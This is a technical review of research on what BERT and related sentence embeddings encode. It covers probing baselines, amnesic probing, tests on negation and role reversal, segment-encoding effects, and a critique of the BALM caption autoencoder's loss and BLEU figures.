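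On average across ten practical tasks, including sentiment, paraphrase and relatedness, the best random encoder scored only 1.7 points below InferSent. It scored 0.4 points above Skip-Thought, which took about a month to train, although Skip-Thought used older word vectors.

Vector size accounts for some of this. On the SentEval word-content task, plain averages with 300 numbers per vector scored 87.5, and the random projection to 4,096 numbers scored 97.1. A longer vector gives the classifier more weights to fit, so comparing BERT's 768 numbers with fastText's 300 probably favors BERT a little.

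Conneau and colleagues had also tested an untrained recurrent network, which used fastText vectors as input and took the maximum in each coordinate. The table shows its scores beside those Jawahar and colleagues reported for BERT.

| Task | Averaged fastText | Untrained recurrent network | BERT's [CLS], best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped words | 50.8 | 70.6 | 87.0 |
| Top constituents | 68.1 | 71.8 | 84.1 |
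| Swapped clauses | 54.8 | 68.3 | 78.7 |
| Subject number | 82.1 | 85.8 | 88.1 |
| Tense | 89.1 | 89.2 | 90.0 |
| Tree depth | 37.1 | 46.2 | 41.3 |
| Odd word out | 54.2 | 73.3 | 65.2 |

BERT's 90% score on the tense probe is hardly evidence that it learned anything about sentences. Its scores on the probes for swapped words, swapped clauses and top constituents are much better evidence, because they are 10 to 16 points higher than the untrained network's.

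The untrained network's 73.3 on the odd-word task is hard to believe. It puzzled Conneau and colleagues too, because the replaced word can be anywhere in the sentence, so information about position shouldn't help. Wieting and Kiela's random recurrent network scored 49.7 on the same task, which is no better than guessing. They warn that details of padding and pooling can accidentally favour one encoder, and something similar may have happened here. Conneau and colleagues' translation network beat BERT on this task with 73.4, but because the untrained network scored almost the same, learning to translate probably contributed nothing.

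These encoders are only partly random, because their word vectors are pretrained. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained recurrent networks on entailment, starting from either GloVe or random word vectors. When they averaged the network's outputs, probes for tense scored 82.5 with GloVe and 61.4 with random vectors. Much of what probes find in a sentence vector may therefore come from the word vectors.

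None of these studies randomised BERT. Voita and Titov ran the closest experiment, on ELMo, keeping the trained input layer and randomising everything above it. One of their tasks was to label semantic roles, such as who performs an action. Accuracy was 81.1% with the input layer alone, 84.4% with random layers on top and 91.9% with trained ones. The description length fell from 381 kilobits with the input layer alone to 365 with random layers and 212 with trained ones. Training therefore made a large difference for this property, which is much closer to meaning than tense is. But the probes received separate vectors for the words involved, so the result doesn't carry over directly to a pooled vector.

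### Sentence length and other shortcuts

A probe can also succeed by detecting something simpler that tends to accompany the property being tested. Conneau and colleagues checked two such shortcuts, sentence length and word counts. Sentence length alone barely helps on most of their tasks. On tree depth, for example, it gives 18.1% accuracy, while always choosing the most common answer gives 17.9%. Word counts help more. A simple classifier based on them scored 77.7% on tense and 68.9% on subject number, even though the target words did not appear in the training data.

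Length is a much bigger problem in *Verifiable but Not Predictable* (Li, Wu and Cui, 2026), which asks whether a sentence embedding reveals how many propositions the sentence contains. A proposition is a minimal, self-contained unit of meaning. "The chef, who was born in Lyon, opened a restaurant" contains at least two, one about the birth and one about the restaurant. The study used MiniLM, from 2021, and two sizes of Qwen3-Embedding, from 2025. All three encoders are newer than BERT and were built to produce sentence embeddings, so the findings aren't direct evidence about frozen BERT.

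Li, Wu and Cui used 6,093 Wikipedia sentences from PropSegmEnt, a collection in which three people split each sentence into propositions. The sentences had an average of 4.18 propositions each, and longer sentences tended to have more (the correlation was 0.749). The researchers trained a linear probe on 5,062 of the sentences and tested it on 539.

| Predictor | Correlation with human count | Correlation after controlling for length | Equal-length pairs ordered correctly |
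|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | 0.810 | about 0 | cannot choose |
| Number of predicates | 0.570 | −0.064 | 48.3% |
| Probe on MiniLM | 0.827 | 0.490 | 69.8% |
| Probe on Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.768 | 0.399 | 66.9% |
| Probe on Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 0.789 | 0.455 | 71.0% |

Token count correlates better with the human proposition counts than the predictions of two of the three probes do. To control for length, Li, Wu and Cui removed whatever the token count could explain from both the predictions and the human counts, then correlated what was left. They also tested 2,341 pairs of sentences with the same number of tokens but different numbers of propositions, checking whether the probe gave the higher count to the sentence with more propositions, which guessing would get right half the time.

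The probes passed both tests, so the embeddings contain some information about the number of propositions beyond length. Their plain correlations are also about as high as the agreement between two human annotators (0.735). But on the longest tenth of the sentences, the probes predicted 1.5 to 2.3 propositions too few on average. The number of predicates (finite verbs and nouns for events) doesn't explain the result, but the probes might be relying on commas and conjunctions, which the study didn't control for.

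An earlier pilot shows how easily this kind of experiment goes wrong. Li, Wu and Cui used only 48 sentences and fitted the whitening on the same sentences they tested. With so many coordinates for so few sentences, the probe could in effect memorise the answers. MiniLM appeared to contain little information about the count, with a length-controlled correlation of 0.14 against 0.58 for a modern encoder. They retracted that result, and in the full study MiniLM had the highest correlation.

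Knowing how many propositions a sentence contains tells us much less than knowing which ones. Li, Wu and Cui also found that the cosine between a sentence and a proposition doesn't show whether the proposition belongs to the sentence, since cosines were around 0.68 to 0.71 either way. They could not reconstruct a sentence's vector as a weighted sum of its propositions' vectors either. A model trained to judge entailment, which reads both texts together, was right for 92.8% of 4,567 pairs.

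The paper goes too far in concluding that the information needed for this check lies in "symbolic inferential space" rather than in the embeddings. Its entailment judge is itself a neural network, and the paper didn't test a classifier trained on pairs of embeddings, which might have succeeded where cosine similarity failed. The cosine tests also began as a pilot on 48 sentences.

### A vector's length and its direction

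Cosine similarity ignores a vector's length, so it would miss any information stored there. In *Probing with Noise*, Klubička and Kelleher (2022) looked for such information in mean-pooled vectors from BERT's last layer, using the ten SentEval tasks. They tested length alone by replacing each vector with a random one of the same length, and direction alone by keeping the direction and choosing a random length. They retrained each probe 50 times to average out chance.

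Their scores are the probability that a probe ranks a random example of the right class above a random example of another class, so random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

| Task | Original vector | Direction only | Length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped words | 0.938 | 0.937 | 0.556 |
| Odd word out | 0.640 | 0.640 | 0.527 |
| Top constituents | 0.956 | 0.955 | 0.509 |
| Tense | 0.914 | 0.912 | 0.501 |

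Length reveals a little about whether a word is out of place, and almost nothing about the other tasks. Sentences with swapped words tend to have shorter vectors. The arithmetic of averaging suggests a reason, because the squared length of the mean is

‖m‖² = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ hᵢ · hⱼ

If a swap makes the token vectors less alike, their dot products fall and their mean gets shorter. Klubička and Kelleher warn that cosine similarity discards this information about length. In their own results, however, a probe given only the vector's direction does practically as well as one given the whole vector, so the loss seems unimportant.

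### Information that goes unused

An encoder can store a property that its training task doesn't require. Ravichander and colleagues trained encoders on entailment pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task. They also trained the same encoders on the same number of ordinary pairs. With the averaged recurrent network, probes for tense scored 82.8 on the encoder trained on past-tense pairs and 82.9 on the one trained on ordinary pairs. Results for subject and object number were similar. A high probing score is therefore poor evidence that an encoder needed the property for its task.

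The encoders in that study were recurrent networks and sums of word vectors. BERT is pretrained to predict words, and information about tense helps with that, so the result may not apply to BERT in the same way.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested BERT itself. They deleted a property from the token vectors in its last layer and checked whether BERT still predicted the right words. To delete part of speech, for example, they first train a linear classifier to predict it. If the classifier relies on a direction w of length 1, they replace each vector h with

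h′ = h − (w · h) w

All the new vectors have a component of 0 along w, so that classifier no longer works. They train another on what remains, remove its direction too, and repeat until a linear classifier does no better than always giving the most common answer. They then feed the altered vectors to BERT's word-prediction layer. Any damage to the vectors might hurt the predictions, so as a control they also remove the same number of random directions.

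In the first experiment, BERT could see the words it had to predict and got about 94% right before any deletion.

| Property deleted | Probe accuracy before deletion | Directions removed | Word accuracy, property deleted | Word accuracy, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
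| Type of name | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

BERT's word predictions clearly depend on part of speech. After removing this information, Elazar and colleagues supplied the correct tags and retrained the output layer. Accuracy rose to 97.3% with the 12-tag set and 92.7% with the 45-tag set, compared with 94.1% originally. By contrast, deleting phrase boundaries does not harm the predictions, even though a probe finds them easily. BERT may use them in earlier layers but not in the last.

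The evidence on grammatical relations is weaker than Elazar and colleagues suggest. To delete this information, they removed 738 of the 768 directions, and removing 738 random directions did nearly as much damage. In a second experiment, they masked the words, as in BERT's pretraining. Accuracy fell from 57.0% to 4.7% whether they deleted grammatical relations or random directions, so by their own criterion there is no evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations when the words are masked. Deleting information about the 12 part-of-speech tags still did more damage than deleting random directions, lowering accuracy to 33.3% compared with 54.6%.

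Elazar and colleagues also report that probe accuracy doesn't correlate with a property's importance to BERT. But they tested only six properties, so they could hardly have detected a correlation, and the number of directions removed varied widely. The phrase-boundary result is enough to prove the narrower point that BERT's last layer can contain easily readable information that its word predictions don't depend on.

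BERT does not make predictions from a pooled vector, so applying the same test to a sentence embedding would need another system that uses the embedding to make predictions. For example, researchers could remove tense from every embedding in a search engine and see whether the search results change.

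## Controlled sentence pairs: who did what to whom, negation and paraphrase

Researchers can also test whether an embedding changes more when they paraphrase the sentence or when they alter its meaning but keep most of the words. Swapping the positions of two people in a sentence barely changes the embeddings from most encoders, including some that do very well on ordinary similarity ratings. Few of these experiments used plain BERT, so part of the evidence about it is indirect.

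### Triplets of sentences

The basic test needs an original sentence s, a paraphrase p with the same meaning, and an altered sentence c with a different one. If distances follow meaning, then

cos(s, p) > cos(s, c)

| Test | Original (s) | Same meaning (p) | Different meaning (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role reversal | Lilly loves Imogen | Imogen is loved by Lilly | Imogen loves Lilly |
| Negation | A rabbit is jumping over the fence | A rabbit is hopping over the fence | A rabbit is not jumping over the fence |
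| Paraphrase | The doctor treated the child | A physician gave the kid medical care | The doctor ignored the child |

Only the order of the cosine scores matters. A sentence and its negation share a topic, so their cosine can be high as long as the paraphrase gets a higher one. In all three rows, the wrong answer shares more words with the original sentence than the right answer does.

Zhu, Li and de Melo (2018) introduced the method in *Exploring Semantic Properties of Sentence Embeddings*. They edited sentences automatically, had annotators check the results, and built five test sets of 445 to 674 items each. The table shows how often three of their five encoders got the order right, in percent.

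| Expected order | Averaged GloVe | Skip-Thought | InferSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym closer than negation | 13.1 | 78.2 | 91.1 |
| "There is no girl…" and "A girl is not…" closer to each other than to "A girl is…" | 1.6 | 23.0 | 85.8 |
| Reported clause closer than negation | 4.6 | 19.5 | 18.5 |
| Passive closer than role reversal | 0.0 | 4.7 | 2.2 |
| Paraphrase closer than scrambled word order | 0.0 | 99.8 | 72.9 |

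InferSent handles negation well, probably because it was trained on entailment pairs, where "no" or "not" often determines the label. All the encoders fail on role reversal. Averaged GloVe vectors have to fail because they ignore word order. InferSent takes word order into account, but its average cosine was still 0.98 between the original and the reversal, and only 0.94 between the original and its passive paraphrase.

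Two of the tests are not entirely fair. In the role-reversal set, "Harley asked Abigail to bake some muffins" becomes "Abigail is asked to bake some muffins", which leaves Harley out, so an encoder that represents both people could reasonably place this passive further from the original. The third test requires "Octel said the purchase was expected" to be closer to "The purchase was expected" than to its own negation. But a company can say something that isn't true, so it isn't obvious which should be closer.

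The paper appeared in July 2018, three months before BERT, so these scores tell us about BERT's predecessors.

### Role swaps and human ratings

Fodor, De Deyne and Suzuki (2024), in *Compositionality and Sentence Meaning*, replaced the expected orderings with human judgments. They wrote 2,800 pairs of one-clause sentences and collected about 20 similarity ratings for each pair. Of these, 1,065 are ordinary pairs, such as two sentences with the same verb but different subjects and objects. The other 1,735 are hard pairs, in which word overlap is a bad guide to meaning:

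- 914 pairs in which two to four elements trade places, such as "The professor asked the student for help" and "The student asked the professor for help"
- 679 pairs in which one sentence has extra detail, such as "The plane crashed in the desert" and "The cargo plane crashed in the rocky desert near the oasis at night"
- 71 paraphrases with few or no words in common
- 71 pairs that describe opposite situations without a word like "not"

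They excluded explicit negation, which they considered especially difficult for vectors. The table gives Spearman correlations with the human ratings, multiplied by 100.

| Method | STS Benchmark | Ordinary pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged context-free word vectors | 68.9 | 80.0 | −29.1 |
| ERNIE 2.0, last layer | 54.9 | 83.4 | 22.7 |
| Sentence-BERT | 83.6 | 86.6 | 14.5 |
| OpenAI embeddings | 83.5 | 89.0 | 18.4 |
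| DefSent | 81.2 | 86.8 | 49.4 |
| Semantic parse only | not tested | 66.6 | 2.9 |
| Semantic roles plus word vectors | not tested | 65.2 | 64.7 |

None of these models is plain BERT. Even the Sentence-BERT model in this comparison is built on MPNet rather than BERT. The closest to BERT is ERNIE 2.0, which has an architecture based on BERT's but was trained on a different set of tasks.

Comparing ERNIE with Sentence-BERT is the most useful way to judge whether similarity training solves the problem. Sentence-BERT scores 29 points higher on the STS Benchmark but 8 points lower on the hard pairs. The models also differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that similarity training hurt performance on the hard pairs, but the training clearly didn't solve the problem. DefSent, a version of RoBERTa fine-tuned on about 100,000 words and their dictionary definitions, did much better on these pairs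 with a single vector per sentence, and Fodor and colleagues don't know why.

The papers behind these encoders date from 2017 to 2022, so the table can't tell us how the best encoders of 2026 would do.

The hard-pair score also depends on more than sensitivity to roles. To do well, an encoder has to rate the two plane-crash sentences as more alike than the two sentences in which the professor and the student trade places. People do so, but the longer plane-crash sentence contains more information, and an embedding that recorded all of it might be far from the shorter sentence's embedding. The swaps alone are better evidence of role sensitivity. People's similarity ratings fell steadily as more elements changed places, while the cosines from Sentence-BERT and OpenAI fell relatively little.

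The parsing results are mixed too. "Semantic parse only" means turning each sentence into a graph of who does what to whom and measuring how far the two graphs overlap. This did badly, partly because such graphs treat words as bare symbols, so "plane" is no closer to "jet" than to "spoon". The successful method combines roles with word vectors. A parser assigns the words to eight roles, including the verb, the agent (who acts) and the patient (who is acted on). The method then averages the word vectors within each role and compares the two sentences role by role:

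similarity = Σ βᵢ cos(rᵢ, rᵢ′) / Σ βᵢ

Here rᵢ and rᵢ′ are the two sentences' vectors for role i. The weight βᵢ is 3 for the verb, 2 for the agent, patient and theme (roughly, the thing involved), and 0.5 for details such as time and place. Suppose the parser labels "help" as the theme and the student as the patient, and that "professor" and "student" have a cosine similarity of 0.5. The swapped pair then scores (3 + 2 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 + 2)/9, or about 0.78, whereas averaging all the word vectors would give 1.

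Fodor and colleagues corrected the parser's output by hand, which might have given their method an unfair advantage. But the method scored 62.7 on the hard pairs with GPT-4 as the parser, so the corrections can't explain much of its performance. A bigger limitation is that they built both the sentences and the method around semantic roles. The method did poorly on the paraphrases and opposites, and it scored more than 20 points below Sentence-BERT on ordinary pairs.

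Fine-tuning helped Sentence-BERT much more when it included hard pairs. The model reached a correlation of 80 to 85 on unseen hard pairs after fine-tuning on a random selection of all the pairs, but only 40 after fine-tuning on the ordinary pairs alone.

### What BERT's own similarities follow

*Picking BERT's Brain* found that the [CLS] vectors of English BERT-base follow the verb most closely, and also measured the influence of the other words. Each score is a rank correlation between two lists of differences between sentences, one computed from the [CLS] vectors and the other from the GloVe vector of a single word in each sentence.

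For sentences like "The person moves a lamp", the correlation was 0.301 for the verb, 0.185 for the object and 0.113 for the subject, compared with 0.017 for a verb that wasn't in the sentence. Adding adjectives left the order unchanged, with the verb at 0.313, the object at 0.132 and the subject at 0.094. The researchers have no explanation for why the correlation was higher for the object than for the subject.

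These numbers show which words move the [CLS] vector most, but not whether it encodes their roles. In the sentences with adjectives, the subjects and objects came from separate lists of ten nouns, so no noun appeared in both roles. The results could be the same if the [CLS] vector encoded only that "lawyer" and "chair" occur, and not who likes what.

The study's experiments on single words come closer to testing roles. One used sentences in which any noun could fill either position, such as "The doctors by the cars are ugly" and "The cars by the doctors are ugly". The vector of "are" followed the subject (0.524) more closely than the other noun (0.478), and a noun absent from the sentence scored 0.440. The subject always came first, however, so the vector might just follow whichever noun comes first. A second experiment avoids this problem by comparing "The person believes that the politician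 loves himself" with the same sentence ending in "him". "Himself" has to mean the politician, the second noun, while "him" can mean the person, the first. In both cases the pronoun's vector followed the correct noun more closely, though the margins were only 0.021 and 0.011. BERT's token vectors therefore contain some information about which noun a verb or pronoun goes with, but it affects their similarities only slightly.

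Properties with little connection to meaning can have a much larger effect. In *The Universe of Utterances According to BERT*, Nikolaev and Padó (2023) looked for whatever varies most among [CLS] vectors, without choosing properties in advance. They ran 6,507 English sentences through BERT-base and used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the vectors vary most, in descending order. The first three directions accounted for 76% of the variance. Nikolaev and Padó then read the sentences at both ends of each of the first five directions.

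One end of the second direction held short conversational replies such as "Probably." One end of the third held short quotations such as "Why?", and a sentence's position along that direction correlated with its length (0.57). The vector of each sentence's main word, usually its verb, showed similar patterns. Even in layer 11, the strongest direction correlated with sentence length, again at 0.57.

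They conclude that the semantic properties of sentences seem largely irrelevant to the [CLS] vectors. That goes too far, because they inspected only the five strongest directions, which show what dominates the vectors but don't rule out meaning stored in weaker ones. They also took the [CLS] vector after an extra layer that BERT uses for next-sentence prediction, a task that would reward telling a chapter title from a line of dialogue.

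### A trace of the sentence's place in the input

An embedding that captures meaning should also stay the same when the meaning does. BERT's pretraining input contains two texts, and BERT adds one learned vector to every token of the first and another to every token of the second. Mickus, Paperno and colleagues (2019), in *What do you mean, BERT?*, call these vectors segment encodings and argue that their effect is still present in the output.

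In each layer, self-attention and the small network form two sublayers, each of which adds its result to its own input x:

output = LayerNorm(Sub(x) + x)

LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation σ, and multiplies each entry by a learned gain g. (It also adds a learned constant.) Since x contains the segment encoding, the sum contains it too, and so does the input to the next sublayer. After L sublayers, a token's vector has the form

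o = õ + (g₁ ⊙ g₂ ⊙ … ⊙ g_L) ⊙ seg / (σ₁σ₂ … σ_L)

where seg is the segment encoding, ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and õ is everything else. Tokens from the first text are therefore shifted one way and tokens from the second another. The formula doesn't settle how large the shift is, because õ also depends on the segment encoding and could cancel it. Only measurement can settle that.

Mickus and colleagues fed BERT-large pairs of consecutive sentences from books. For each word, they grouped its vectors by whether they came from first or second sentences, then compared each group's vectors with its own average and with the other group's average. Every group was closer to its own average, but this would happen with any two groups, even random ones, because a group's average is the point with the smallest mean squared distance to its members. The gap was smaller for frequent words,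 which chance would also produce.

Their test on sentence similarity is more convincing. They summed each sentence's token vectors and compared the sums by cosine similarity. When BERT processed the two sentences of a pair separately, the correlation with human ratings was 48.2 on the STS Benchmark and 58.7 on SICK-R. When it processed both in one input, the correlations fell to 35.9 and 37.0. Word2vec scored 37.0 and 53.4.

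The segment encodings may cause only part of this drop. In a joint input, the second sentence's words also have later positions, and self-attention mixes information between the two sentences. A cleaner experiment would embed the same sentence alone twice, once with each segment encoding. People usually embed sentences one at a time, so every sentence gets the same segment encoding. This shifts them all in nearly the same way and should have little effect on their ranking by cosine.

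### Small distances and consistent directions

A linear classifier can tell a sentence from its negation even when their cosine similarity is close to 1, if negation moves embeddings in a consistent direction. A failed triplet test is therefore evidence against using cosine similarity for search, but much weaker evidence that the embedding lacks the information.

Freenor and Alvarez (2025), in *Mapping Semantic & Syntactic Relationships with Geometric Rotation*, looked for such a direction in seven languages, using multilingual BERT and two newer encoders, bge-m3 and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. They treated embeddings as points on a sphere and measured the step from each sentence to its negated version. They then rotated these steps into a common frame, averaged them, and applied the average step to new sentences. The predicted vectors had an average cosine of 0.788 with the embeddings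 of the real negated sentences, and the averages for different models and languages ranged from 0.686 to 0.918.

That result is less impressive than it sounds, because sentences are often already close to their negations. If the usual cosine between them were 0.9, a method that returned the original vector unchanged would score 0.9. The prediction would have to score higher than that to show that negation has a consistent direction.

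Nikolaev and Padó tested a more general version of the idea, in their study of semantic subspaces. They looked for a matrix M that maps frozen embeddings to a smaller space where distance matches human ratings. For sentence vectors u and v whose rated difference in meaning is d, on a scale from 0 to 1, training minimises

(‖Mu − Mv‖ − d)²

When each sentence was represented by the average of BERT-large's last layer, distances between sentences had a correlation of 58 with the STS Benchmark ratings. Using a learned matrix to map the 1,024 numbers in each average to 64 raised the correlation to 71, and mapping them to only 8 gave 63. Distances in part of BERT's space therefore match the ratings much better than distances in the whole space. But these are the usual STS pairs, so the matrix may have learned to pick out shared words. The result doesn't show that this part of the space would separate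 "Lilly loves Imogen" from "Imogen loves Lilly".

They also trained matrices to place a sentence closer to one it entails than to one that contradicts it. This worked for most pretrained models on two standard entailment collections, SNLI and MNLI. On ANLI, a collection designed to be difficult for language models, only the largest models' embeddings were useful. Contradictions in SNLI and MNLI often contain telltale words such as "nobody", so a matrix could succeed there by moving every sentence with such a word far from the rest.

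Role reversal is a harder case for this reply than negation because reversal is a relation between two sentences, while negation is a property of one. If changing "the dog bit the man" to "the man bit the dog" adds a vector d to the embedding, changing it back adds −d, so no single direction can represent reversal.

Averaging creates a further problem. Suppose BERT marked the biter by adding a vector r to its token vector and the bitten by adding q, whichever nouns they were. Leaving out "the", the two averages would be

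(dog + r + bit + man + q) / 3 and (man + r + bit + dog + q) / 3

Suppose BERT marked the biter by adding the same vector to whichever noun filled that role, and marked the one bitten with another fixed vector. The averages for "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" would then be identical. Each noun's token vector would clearly show its role, but the average would lose who bit whom. The average can keep that information only if the mark depends on the noun, so that being the biter changes "dog" differently from "man". BERT's layers can produce such marks, but a probe that finds roles in the token vectors doesn't show that they do.

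Fodor and colleagues' results hint that pooled vectors contain something useful. They trained small neural networks to predict the human ratings from two frozen embeddings, each reduced to eight numbers. With random training and test pairs, the larger networks reached correlations of 70 to 80 for all four encoders, including ERNIE. Networks trained without hard pairs failed on them. A network could also learn to lower its rating for nearly identical vectors, because they usually mean a swap, without being able to tell whether the professor asked for help or was asked for it.

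## Rebuilding a sentence from its pooled vector

Probes and controlled pairs test properties that researchers choose in advance, while reconstruction requires a decoder to write out the whole sentence. Cheng and Callison-Burch rebuilt image captions from mean-pooled BERT vectors and concluded that these vectors are good sentence embeddings. Their experiment supports a weaker claim, because they fine-tuned BERT and did not measure how much of each caption the decoder could have guessed.

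### An autoencoder for image captions

An autoencoder is a network that turns its input into a code and rebuilds the input from that code. Cheng and Callison-Burch's autoencoder, BALM, uses the pretrained English BERT-base as its encoder. It averages the token vectors from the last layer into a single vector of 768 numbers, which becomes the starting state of the decoder. The decoder is a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a small recurrent network that writes one token at a time. At each step, it updates its state and uses the new state to compute a probability for each of the 28,996 word pieces in the vocabulary.

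The captions come from the dataset described in *Multi30K* (Elliott, Frank and colleagues, 2016). It has one English caption for each of 31,014 photographs, with a professional German translation. The English captions average 11.9 words. *Multichannel Generative Language Model* (2020) gives the usual division as 29,000 captions for training, 1,014 for validation and 1,000 for testing. Cheng and Callison-Burch trained for 200 passes over the data, which took about 20 hours.

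For a caption with tokens x₁, …, xₙ and embedding z, the training loss is the average over positions t of

−ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, z)

The decoder therefore predicts each token from the embedding and the correct previous tokens, even if its own earlier predictions were wrong. Cheng and Callison-Burch used this technique, called teacher forcing, to help the decoder learn the ends of sentences early in training.

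The loss settled at 0.012, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.988 (e^(−0.012)) for the correct token. Guessing at random among all the word pieces would give a loss of 10.27. The reconstructions had a BLEU score of 0.605, and the paper prints four of them.

| Kind of sentence | Original | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Training caption | a brown dog is drinking water out of a bowl. | identical |
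| Test caption | there is a young girl on her cellphone while skating. | identical |
| Written to resemble a caption | a student is shouting at his computer. | a teenager is checking at his computer. |
| Conversation | hey chris, i think that this work is pretty good. | this good , this , this have have about this . . |

Cheng and Callison-Burch say that the third reconstruction has roughly the right syntax and similar words, and that the fourth captures only the sentiment. "Teenager" is close to "student", but checking is not much like shouting, and only the word "good" conveys any sentiment in the fourth. They conclude that practitioners are right to treat mean-pooled BERT as a "rich sentence embedding", and that it captures all the salient features of English, at least in image captions.

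### A loss that doesn't fit the BLEU score

The two headline numbers probably come from different captions. If each token of a 12-token caption has a probability of 0.988, the whole caption has a probability of 0.988¹², or about 0.87. This calculation still holds under teacher forcing, because a decoder that works from its own output also receives the correct previous words until its first mistake. If it picked tokens according to their probabilities, it should therefore reproduce about 87% of captions perfectly.

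A decoder that always picks the most likely token might do slightly worse. It can pick the wrong token only when the correct one has a probability of at most one half, and each such token adds at least 0.69 to the caption's loss. The average loss for a 12-token caption is 12 × 0.012, or 0.144, so at most about a fifth of the captions can contain a mistake.

A BLEU score of 0.605 implies many more mistakes. If each token is correct with probability a, independently of the others, a sequence of k tokens is correct with probability aᵏ. BLEU takes the geometric mean over sequences of one to four tokens, so it would be about a^2.5. With a = 0.988, BLEU would be 0.97. A BLEU of 0.605 corresponds to a = 0.82, or about two wrong tokens per caption and only 9% of captions perfect. These figures are rough because real errors are not independent, but the gap is far too large to be explained by dependence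 between errors.

The paper does not make clear which captions were used for the loss and which for the BLEU score. The most likely explanation for the gap between the two is that the loss was computed on training captions and the BLEU score on others. Cheng and Callison-Burch's translation model, which reuses the decoder, supports this explanation, since its loss is almost the same (0.014) but its BLEU score is only 0.248. The loss may also include the padding tokens added to shorter captions in a batch. These are easy to predict, but there would have to be many times more of them than real tokens to explain the gap.

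The printed examples make the decoder look better than its BLEU score does. The test caption is one of the sample sentences that Elliott and colleagues use to illustrate their dataset, so it was probably not chosen at random. All four reconstructions have as many tokens as the originals, and the incoherent one reaches that length by ending in two full stops. The program may have stopped the decoder at the correct length, which would have given it information that should have come from the vector.

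### What the decoder can predict without the vector

Anyone can guess that "bowl" follows "a brown dog is drinking water out of a". A decoder given the correct previous words can do the same, so part of its success comes from learned patterns of English, or at least of captions, rather than from the embedding.

Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015), in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, found that such a decoder may make no use of the embedding. They trained a variational autoencoder, which adds a penalty for storing information in the sentence's code. Without special measures, training reliably produced a code that held no information, and the decoder became an ordinary language model. Even the best version whose decoder received the correct previous words stored at most about 3 bits per sentence on the test data, and it predicted the sentences no better than a language model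 without a code.

They then weakened the decoder by hiding the previous words, which were an easier source of information than the code. With all of them hidden, the decoder used the code, which held up to 22 bits per sentence. The total loss on a test sentence, including the penalty, fell from 135 to 125.

BALM has no penalty for storing information, so its decoder is less likely to ignore the vector. On unseen captions, a loss of 0.012 would be impossible without the vector, because the first word, "a", doesn't reveal that the next is "brown". But the decoder can memorise training captions. Picking out one caption from 29,000 takes only about 15 bits, and the first few correct words provide many of those. The decoder's output layer alone has about 22 million weights, while all the English captions together contain 357,172 words. Cheng and Callison-Burch used a very high dropout rate of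 0.8 to discourage memorising, but the mismatch between the loss and the BLEU score suggests that it happened anyway.

In *Less is More*, Lu, He and colleagues (2021) split the expected loss into two parts: how far the decoder's probabilities are from the true ones, and how uncertain each word remains given the previous words and the vector. A strong decoder reduces the first part, and the second shrinks as more previous words become available. They argue that both can be low even if the vector is random.

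"Low" needs some care here, since a random vector leaves all the uncertainty that the previous words don't remove. The vector's own contribution is the difference it makes, added up over the positions:

I(x; z) = Σₜ [H(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) − H(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, z)]

This sum is the mutual information between the sentence and its embedding. To estimate it, one would train a second decoder without the vector and measure how much higher its loss is on unseen captions. Cheng and Callison-Burch compared their decoder's loss only with that of random guessing among 28,996 tokens, a much weaker baseline.

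Lu and colleagues also show that a model can reconstruct text well without producing good embeddings. They tested Optimus, an autoencoder that joins BERT to the language model GPT-2 through the [CLS] vector. After further training for search, it scored 0.244 on a measure of how near the top of the results the first relevant passage appears, compared with 0.310 for ordinary BERT. When a decoder had access to all the previous words, its internal vectors resembled the encoder's [CLS] vector only near the start of the text. The encoder may therefore learn to record little beyond the first few words.

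Their remedy was a three-layer decoder that could attend only to the previous two tokens. An encoder pretrained with it scored 0.329, compared with 0.320 for a BERT they pretrained in the same way. The problem should be milder for BALM's captions, because the search passages average more than 450 tokens and GPT-2 is far stronger than a GRU.

An encoder may learn good sentence vectors even if the decoder is never given the correct previous words. *Speeding up Context-based Sentence Representation Learning with Non-autoregressive Convolutional Decoding* (2017) compares decoders for encoders that learn by predicting the surrounding text. Training with a decoder that predicted all the words at once gave sentence vectors about as good as training with one that predicted the words one by one.

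Teacher forcing also makes failures harder to interpret. During training, the correct word replaces every mistake before the next step, so the model gets no practice in continuing after an error (*Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority*, 2026). When the decoder then has to work from its own output, one wrong word can lead to others (*Looking beyond the next token*, 2025). BALM's reconstruction of the sentence to Chris goes wrong at the first word, with "this" in place of "hey". The paper doesn't state whether the decoder was working from its own output. If it was, that first mistake could have caused the remaining nonsense even if the vector contained the other words.

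### What BERT learned during the experiment

Cheng and Callison-Burch let the reconstruction error change BERT's weights as well as the decoder's, to make the decoder's task easier. The 200 passes over the captions, in batches of 40, amount to about 145,000 updates. With that much training, BERT could have learned to encode tokens differently, such as by marking each noun according to its role, so that the average would keep the information needed to rebuild the sentence. The experiment therefore can't show whether the pretrained vectors already contained this information. Training the same decoder with BERT frozen would have tested this directly.

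The captions are also a narrow sample of English. They contain no questions, commands or abstract statements, as Cheng and Callison-Burch acknowledge, and mostly describe people and animals doing visible things. A reader could reconstruct many of them from a list of their words, without knowing the order. For example, "a, a, bowl, brown, dog, drinking, is, of, out, water" is enough to recover the original sentence.

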